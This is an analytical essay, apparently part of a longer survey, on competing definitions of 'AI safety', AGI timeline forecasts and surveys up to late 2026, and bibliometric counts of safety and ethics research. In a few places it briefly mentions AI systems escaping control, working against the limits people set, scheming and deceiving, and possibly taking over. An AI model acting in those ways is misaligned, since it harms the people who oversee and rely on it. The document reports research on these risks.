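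Few people other than specialists use the longer name. It was useful when Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI safety institute, because his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Krueger says that in most conversation "AI safety" again means preventing extinction, although it still covers other things. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

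### Any work that reduces harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the widest definition with serious arguments behind it. They count research as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, research on bias or surveillance counts as much as research on preventing a machine from escaping control.

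Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but don't act accordingly. Some count only work on catastrophes as AI safety. Others treat it as a branch of engineering, which would exclude a philosopher's argument about whether intelligent machines will seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which of the three definitions would be best to adopt, based on how well each explains what the field's research has in common and how much harm it would help prevent.

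Harding and Kirk-Giannini's explanatory argument is good. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both were in the text it learned from. Methods for seeing what happens inside a model, or for making it behave predictably with strange inputs, are much the same whatever the harm. Limiting the field to catastrophes would exclude such work or force researchers to add a paragraph about future systems to papers on present ones. They suspect that this paragraph serves to show who belongs to the field, because the people who write it are those who already believe in the catastrophe.

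The practical argument is weaker. They imagine three research communities, one for each definition, and conclude that the one that picks projects purely by how much harm they prevent will prevent the most. But that conclusion follows almost directly from how the community is defined. Real funders do not know how much harm a project will prevent, and that is what they disagree about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at ten percent and someone who puts it at one in a million can both accept the wide definition and still rank the same two projects in opposite orders.

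That also weakens their answer to people who fear that work on catastrophic risks would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would no longer get priority automatically but would keep it if deserved, though they suspect it will not. Anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is high has a reason to prefer a protected field with its own budget, much as people set up cancer institutes without claiming that cancer is the only disease.

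The best defence of the wide definition is that it leaves room for specialists, just as a cancer institute is still part of medicine and its doctors read the same journals as other doctors when they need to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendations fit this defence. They call for shared conferences, open funding and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety, the widest serious one, does not include all of AI ethics. It is limited to reducing harm, so it leaves out much of the work on who has the right to use power and what people are owed after they are injured.

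### Creep, and where it starts

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe the widening without saying whether it is good. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Its meaning then expanded vertically, to include milder acts such as a single or unintended unkindness, and horizontally, to include new settings such as offices and the internet.

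They measure creep in "safety" against the term's meaning in safety science, the engineering tradition that includes Leveson's system safety. In that tradition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that the term has expanded horizontally to cover systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically from injury and severe trauma down to anxiety, low mood and dependence on chatbots.

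They see some benefits in the wider meaning, since a company that has to write a safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe for a given use, must now say which harms it means and who might suffer them. They also report complaints. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to deal with discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off workers.

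Fearnley and Habli compare examples but do not count how often each sense of "safety" is used. They show the undisputed fact that people use the word in these wide senses, but not how fast those uses have spread or whether they now outnumber the narrow ones.

Their starting point is also open to a historical objection. "Creep" suggests one word with one original meaning. But Yampolskiy had superhuman machines in mind when he proposed "AI safety engineering" in 2011, as did CSER when it listed its "AI safety researchers" in January 2015. Among these people, "AI safety" included existential risk from the start, and cars and robots came later. What Fearnley and Habli call one expansion looks more like two traditions that met in 2015 and began to share a name. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, but they make little of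 this in their main argument.

The baseline is better justified by its present use than by its history. International standards for cars and industrial equipment use it, and manufacturers cite those standards to show that they have met their legal duties. If a carmaker calls its driving software "safe", a regulator needs to know whether this means only that it avoids crashes or also that it is fair, which can require a fixed definition.

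### A lane change

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf raises an objection that does not depend on which harms count. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that AI researchers have confused safety with a system doing what somebody intended. In engineering, a statement of what people want from a system is a requirement, so value alignment is a kind of requirement. Safety means that the system does not harm its surroundings, and doing what somebody intended may itself cause harm.

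Her example is a self-driving car approaching a turn. The requirement is to move into the correct lane in time. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Invented numbers show how the two can conflict. Suppose the car is doing 20 metres per second and another car is coming up behind in the lane it needs, at a legal 25. If the first car pulls across, the second must lose *v* = 5 metres per second before it has closed the gap *d* between them. The gentlest steady braking that avoids a collision is

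*a* = *v*² ÷ 2*d*.

With a gap of 5 metres this comes to 2.5 m/s², which is over the limit. With 10 metres it is 1.25 m/s², which seems fine, but if the other driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before braking starts, and the answer is 2.5 again. The car must stay in its lane to keep everybody safe, even though it may miss the turn and fail its passenger. Pulling across would do what the passenger wanted, but it would endanger the other driver, who never agreed to the risk.

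An alignment researcher can reply that the passenger does not want a crash either, so "take the next turn" expressed the passenger's wishes only crudely, and a car that understood them properly would wait. This is essentially Wiener's point about the bottle factory. It is a fair answer, but it makes the other driver's safety depend on the passenger being considerate, whereas the 2 m/s² limit also protects the other driver from an inconsiderate passenger. Khlaaf adds that good intentions do not remove the need to look for hazards, since complex systems cause harm even when they meet well-meant specifications.

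Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, takes nearly the opposite view and defines safety as the absence of harmful malfunctions in a system's intended uses. He imagines CritIs, an AI that terrorists use to attack power and water supplies. By this definition, CritIs is perfectly safe if it never malfunctions, although it is plainly unethical. Baum accepts this odd result because he thinks that otherwise nobody could call a system safe without first settling what is morally permissible.

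I think most engineers would say Khlaaf has the better argument, because the engineer's definition already involves values. Someone had to decide that imposing 2 m/s² of braking on a stranger was acceptable.

Her approach is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. It relies on an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions a system is built for, such as motorways in dry weather. Language models have no such description, and Khlaaf says this makes their risks intractable to assess. She proposes choosing an application and assessing the model for that. This would help a hospital that wants to buy a chatbot, but it would help less with a machine that might work against the limits people set for it, because an analyst would then have to know what the machine was trying to do. Alignment would in that case be part of the evidence for safety, though not the same thing as safety.

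Writers who appeal to engineering still disagree about which harms count. Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others. Fearnley and Habli start from the same tradition but treat algorithmic bias as one of the topics that crept into "AI safety".

### Present harms and distant ones

Critics from AI ethics have a more political objection, that the term puts imagined disasters ahead of harms people already suffer. Raji and Dobbe (2024) make the technical version of this objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper whose references stop at 2020. They took three of the five problems listed in 2016 and looked for real failures that matched.

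In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian. The person at the wheel could have stopped the car but had been looking at a phone. The crash resembles unsafe exploration, since Uber was collecting data on public roads with a system it expected to fail sometimes. Managers could review how test drivers behaved, but investigators found that "they rarely did so". The official cause was an inadequate safety culture. Two years earlier a Tesla on autopilot had driven into a white truck that its software did not distinguish from the sky. That driver could also have braked at any time, but had come to rely too much on the system to be ready.

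Raji and Dobbe also question the assumption that side effects are accidents. Netflix released data on its customers' viewing for a competition to improve its recommendations, and some customers sued over their privacy. A company can know about a harm and accept it because other people bear it. Labelling disturbing images for low pay harms workers before the system has done anything. Defining accidents as unintended behaviour leaves these cases out, so engineers could solve all five problems without addressing them.

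The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in a 2023 article, which Fearnley and Habli quote, that making AI safe has to include protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Nelson had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Other critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, have questioned whether the "AI safety" community contributes anything.

Leaving a topic out of the definition of "AI safety" does not by itself rank it lower. Amodei and colleagues put fairness under another heading and said that it was urgent. The complaint becomes serious when money and invitations go to work labelled "AI safety", as Musk's 10 million dollars did. Researchers who study discrimination then lose out, whatever anyone thinks of their research. Scholars have since measured how far apart the two groups' papers are.

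People who worry about extinction have a strong answer to critics who call that risk "distant". The critics' description was reasonable, since those people chose the label "long-term" themselves. But if very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, the risk falls on people alive today as well as their remote descendants. The same people could suffer both AI's present harms and a catastrophe, in which those with the least power now would hardly be better placed.

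This answer addresses the date but not the evidence. The investigators' report explains how the woman in Tempe died, while the case for extinction still depends largely on argument and on experiments with weaker systems. People disagree about how much weight to give a possible disaster compared with a known harm, and changing the terms will not resolve that disagreement.

Because both groups use the name "AI safety", each has had to face the other's opponents. Early efforts to make language models safer included work against racial and gender bias. Krueger says that the Trump administration and some technology companies have since used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He is not sure how well this has worked, but some people have begun to say "AI security" instead of "AI safety".

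## Forecasts and surveys: how the expected date moved

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Many others have since estimated when something similar will arrive, and such an estimate is now usually called a timeline. These dates are much better evidence of what people expected than of what will happen. They are also hard to compare, because definitions of AGI differ.

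### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions, going back to the 1950s, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental ability, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. One cynical explanation, from the discussion of *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 blog post on the same question, is that such a date is close enough to earn the forecaster some credit but far enough away that he will have retired before a wrong prediction can embarrass him.

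Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. This finding circulated for four years before Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet. They had thought one column showed whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. As a result, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

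AI Impacts, the research project where Grace worked, cut the 95 predictions to 65 in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by removing duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's prediction, and entries that were not about general AI. The remaining data partly support the joke that AI always stays the same distance away. If that were true, the year of a prediction would be unrelated to how many years ahead it looked, and the correlation between the two is only 0.13. But the six earliest predictions, all from before 1980, were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent.

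Armstrong then counted the predictions again by group. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. The joke therefore fits people working on AGI better than the field as a whole, although these groups are very small.

The predicted date for human-level AI kept moving later for sixty years, which shows that forecasters had little idea how far away it was. This doesn't mean it will never arrive, since people would still have been saying "twenty years" shortly before it did.

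### What researchers said when asked

People usually publish predictions by choice, and a startling date gets more attention. AI Impacts compared seven early surveys with public statements by people similar to the respondents. Three of the surveys gave dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements did, and the other four roughly agreed with them.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of researchers and conference-goers when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They received 170 replies, and the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that such a machine would exist by 2040.

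AI Impacts ran larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2061. The date was almost the same in the 2022 survey, at 2060, but in the 2023 survey it was 13 years earlier, at 2047. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the AI Impacts work as showing that the release significantly changed how participants saw progress. The 2023 survey also invited people from more conferences, so the groups were not quite the same.

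The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than ChatGPT did. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could be built to do any human job, rather than any task, better and more cheaply. In 2023 their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. Yet a job consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every job. Forecasts were also later when AI Impacts named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. A single figure from such a survey therefore depends partly on how the question was asked, but a change between two surveys with the same question can still be informative.

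Field surveyed 111 AI experts and published the result in January 2025. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42 percent agreed that this was "too far away to be worth worrying about".

### The dates of 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers chose to use it. Among the 59 people who let the organisers share their answers, the median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033, and half of the answers lay between 2031 and 2036.

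The median respondent also put the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100 at 25 percent. The mean was 34 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction and didn't specify a cause, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

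A broader group gave a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that a standing panel gave in April and May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

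The median expert saw an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happened, expected it in 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent later than that, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast passes 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so the overall date is somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

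Another oddity is that the question asks when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so someone who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than they expect AGI itself. Critics had complained about the same kind of framing in an earlier report on the panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised that report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

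The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has the earliest dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. When it was published in April 2025, its authors considered that the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers, had slipped to late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

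### What moved the shortest forecasts

Much of the group's evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how hard a task is by how long a human specialist takes to do it. It then estimates an AI's chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person time *t*, by fitting a curve that can be written as

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *H* − ln *t*))),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the AI's time horizon, the task length at which its chance is one half. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is not how long an AI can work alone, since it usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

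METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about a 2026 revision, converts this to growth of about 3.3 times a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, which works out to growth of about 10 times a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

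The measurements have known weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore far easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, which real work often lacks. METR itself has found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

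The forecasters knew that the link to a date was weak. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, if any would. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's version of their simplest model works like this:

1. AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast, so the gain over working without it is 2 − 1 = 1.
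2. An automated coder would correspond to 20 times, a gain of 19.
3. Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings.
4. At 5 months each, that is 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current speed-up. With that value, the same calculation gives almost nine doublings and a date in spring 2030. The employees whose estimates suggested the higher values probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the update concedes.

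In November, a different kind of evidence from METR moved the forecast again. In a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. All of the forecasters now thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

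Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

| When | Who answered | What had to arrive | Expected date |
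|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s onwards | 65 public predictions, as corrected by AI Impacts | Human-level AI | Median 2037 for "more likely than not" |
| 2012–13 | 170 researchers and conference-goers (Müller and Bostrom) | AI able to do most professions as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same; any occupation | 50% by 2060; 50% by 2164 |
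| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same; any occupation | 50% by 2047; 50% by 2116 |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 50% by 2033; 25% by 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | If before 2100: experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
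| August 2026 | 3 forecasters (Lifland and colleagues) | Automated coder | Medians November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 |
| November 2026 | 6 forecasters (Lifland and colleagues) | AI better than the best human AI researchers; AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 |

### Why the dates differ

Forecasters give different dates partly because they define the event they are predicting differently. An AI that can replace programmers might arrive years before one that can replace plumbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things a timeline may refer to, including a given ability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death.

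Definitions explain less of the gap between the summit and the expert panel, which is 17 years even before allowing for the panel's "if". The summit gave the earlier date even though its definition was harder to meet in two ways. It included physical jobs, and several respondents said they would have given an earlier date without them. It also required machines to do the work more cheaply than people, while the panel allowed up to five times the cost of human labour. The panel's definition was stricter about quality, since it required top-tier performance in every desk occupation.

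The forecasters also disagree about what will happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts, across all questions, to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. In August, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder was 2030, but his 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

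Comparing surveys of different people can also exaggerate how fast opinion moves. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040. It used a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

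### Do these surveys just ask believers?

Critics of the summit survey objected that it had polled people chosen partly for their views. People who expect AGI in 2100 seldom make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, so such a group will lean towards early dates as well as high risks. One critic added that the organisers had recommended essays by prominent members before polling everyone, then presented the results as the beliefs of leaders in the field.

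An organiser accepted that the group was heavily selected for its views, as would be expected at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the essays had influenced the answers as much as the critic implied. The organiser thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that many had probably already considered the questions. The published results also included a warning that the respondents were self-selected.

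Older data suggest how large the selection effect might be. Among predictions made since 2000 in the AI Impacts collection, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The dates from the summit and the expert panel were 2033 and 2050. The match is partly luck, because the definitions differed and the groups were small, but in both cases the people most committed to the subject gave a date 17 or 18 years earlier than the other group.

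Whether selection matters depends on the survey's purpose. The people who make the field's plans are the right people to ask what it is planning for, but readers should not treat their median as a neutral estimate of when AGI will arrive.

But a broader sample is not necessarily more accurate. The expert panel's median forecast was that the best AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster in the AI safety community who has since joined METR, also underestimated progress. In January she guessed that AI would complete 24-hour tasks with 50 percent success at the end of the year. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that this already looked much too conservative. *AI 2027*, by contrast, had overestimated progress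 in 2025.

### What a nearer date changes

The date when people expect advanced AI affects which projects seem worth starting. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein could recommend pure theory without settling on a date, and OpenAI's superalignment team later gave itself four years. Neither plan is much use to someone who expects it next year.

Some organisations have said they changed course partly because time might be short. In January 2024 MIRI, after two decades of technical work, put policy and public communication first because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its pessimism about the research mattered at least as much as any expected date. In March 2025 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which had covered many of the world's problems, announced that it would concentrate on AGI, partly because it thought companies might plausibly build it by 2030.

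The summit survey shows a similar link between dates and priorities. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards the view that people working on existential risk should put more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less. The survey cannot show which belief came first, and people who fear a takeover may also be more inclined to believe that AGI is near.

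The AI Futures Project's writing changed most visibly. In April 2025 the group wrote that "AI 2027 is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it was aiming for accuracy. Its November 2026 update says that if the superhuman researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent to pause" or substantially slow the development of the most powerful AI. The group had already published proposals for slowing down, so the new date made an existing demand more pressing. Paul Christiano, who had once pictured AI systems as a multitude of helpful assistants, also called for a pause that month. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

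In these texts a forecast works much like one of Koselleck's mobilising concepts, because accepting the date commits the reader to acting on it. The forecast also changes who must act, since a researcher can work on a theory alone but only companies and governments can stop a training run. On the day METR published its estimate, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also linked the forecast to action, putting the finding and the demand for a slowdown in one headline.

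Such a forecast is hard to check afterwards. The November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but the forecasters want companies and governments to slow it down. If that happens and 2027 passes uneventfully, the forecast will be neither confirmed nor refuted. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He objects to any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and to plans that have no fallback if such an AI comes later.

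## Counts of papers and authors

Since 2020 several teams have counted papers, a method called bibliometrics, to find out what researchers work on. Forecasts don't show this, since someone who expects AGI by 2033 may still work on getting programs to recognise blurred photographs. All the counts show that research on AI safety has grown, but they differ greatly on how fast it grew and what it is about, mostly because each team defined the field differently.

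### Two early pictures of the field

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for work published between 1985 and 2019. They wrote a query for each topic and adjusted it until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. Activity rose significantly from 2015. The Puerto Rico conference took place that year, but deep learning was also booming, and these figures can't separate the two causes.

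Most of the growth came from research on making AI explainable. One query for this topic required only the word "explainable" and a term such as "machine learning", so it would have matched a paper on explaining credit scores to loan officers. Juric and colleagues found far fewer papers on reward hacking and ways of interrupting a machine, which they considered longer-term topics. They put "friendly AI" and "existential risk" in their query for AI ethics, so Yudkowsky's subject falls under ethics in their data, although later counts put it under safety.

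Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read the papers more closely for *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, then discarded any that lacked a clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 by the kind of risk each addressed.

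The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups was "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as a classifier that fails because some of its training examples are mislabeled. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained proofs about machines that rewrite their own code and the few papers on existential risk. They concluded that the breadth of the research challenges the habit of equating AI safety with existential risk.

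Their result is partly a product of the search, which included the term "robust" and so picked up papers on robustness. Ideas from the older texts also appear outside the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put the mismatch between a machine's goals and people's preferences under "lack of control enforcement", a larger group that also includes training language models on human feedback. The size of the smallest group therefore understates how much research deals with problems that Wiener or Yudkowsky would have recognised.

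### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". In a trial, this search wrongly labeled 41 percent of unrelated papers as safety and 56 percent as ethics. They therefore used a language model to filter the matching papers by title and abstract, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

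The co-author network includes the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers. In it, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, well above the share when the labels were shuffled at random. Among collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent.

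These percentages fit together in only one way. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1 percent.

Of the 4,564 people in the network, 2,328, or 51 percent, had published work that matched both lists of terms. The percentage allows for only two kinds of author, so Roytburg and Miller must have left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. The divide is wide between people whose work matched only one list, but they make up only about half of the network.

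Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the groups fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths from one group to the other. The figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network. Their evidence on distance is also mixed. Five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, 23.6 percent of pairs within safety and 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics.

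*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the text of 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers. Words for catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers, and words such as "injustice" almost only in the ethics papers. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

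They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers belonged to a category they call "disengagement" and describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description is too strong, since a paper on noisy data has no particular reason to discuss ethics. Surprisingly, only 32 papers openly attacked the other field's approach, so the quarrel between safety and ethics rarely appears in the research papers. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks.

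### From 34 papers to 1,282

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the most detailed count, covering 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. In 2020, 34 of these were about AI safety, or 0.5 percent of the year's papers. In 2025 there were 1,282, or 6.4 percent. The number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Papers on ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

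The mix of topics also changed. In 2020, 55.9 percent of safety papers were about understanding what happens inside models, and by 2025 that had fallen to 32.5 percent. Papers on attacking, training and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the theory of ideal reasoning that MIRI had championed, fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. The number of agent foundations papers went from about six to about eight, but their share fell because almost everyone who joined the field worked on something else.

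Of the 2,182 safety papers across all six years, only 28 dealt mainly with the dangers most prominent in public warnings. Fourteen were on scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims, and eleven tested for dangerous capabilities. Two were on control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its users, and one was on biological risk.

Silva and Oduro gave a language model written definitions and had it sort the papers, by title and abstract, into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. They instructed it to keep doubtful cases. It kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics. A second pass scored how central the concern was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal, and dropped those that scored 1.

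They checked the labels by running a different company's model on samples. The two models agreed on 98 percent of decisions in the first pass, but the second was shakier. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for the agreement two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which they agree and *pₑ* the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. On whether a paper's concern was central enough to keep, the models agreed in 85 percent of cases, yet kappa was only 0.46. The chance agreement must therefore have been about 72 percent. It is high because most papers pass, so two careless raters who passed nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Another measure, which copes better with lopsided labels, gave 0.79.

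One author then read the 34 papers on which the models gave different answers at this step, and agreed with the main model's answer on 29. This check missed any paper that both models had misjudged. The weak step affects the totals more than the trend, because it removed nearly a third of the safety candidates but the counts before and after it rise in almost the same way.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

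Silva and Oduro did the counting to test an argument about race. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois "Man", as the model for all human beings and defines Black people as his opposite. In their view, the scope of AI safety similarly determines whose well-being stands for everyone's, and so whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose as merely "bias". They argue that anti-Blackness, which was used to justify slavery and colonialism, is already catastrophic, and that no technology can be safe until people address it.

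They said in advance that three results would count against them: research on racial harm spreading into the mainstream conferences along with safety research, safety papers using evidence from people and deployed systems about as often as ethics papers do, and authors describing racial harm in the language of safety. They found none of these. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Among 254 papers focused on race, three described the harm in safety terms. Even papers showing that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English appeared as ethics papers, although such filters are meant to make models safer.

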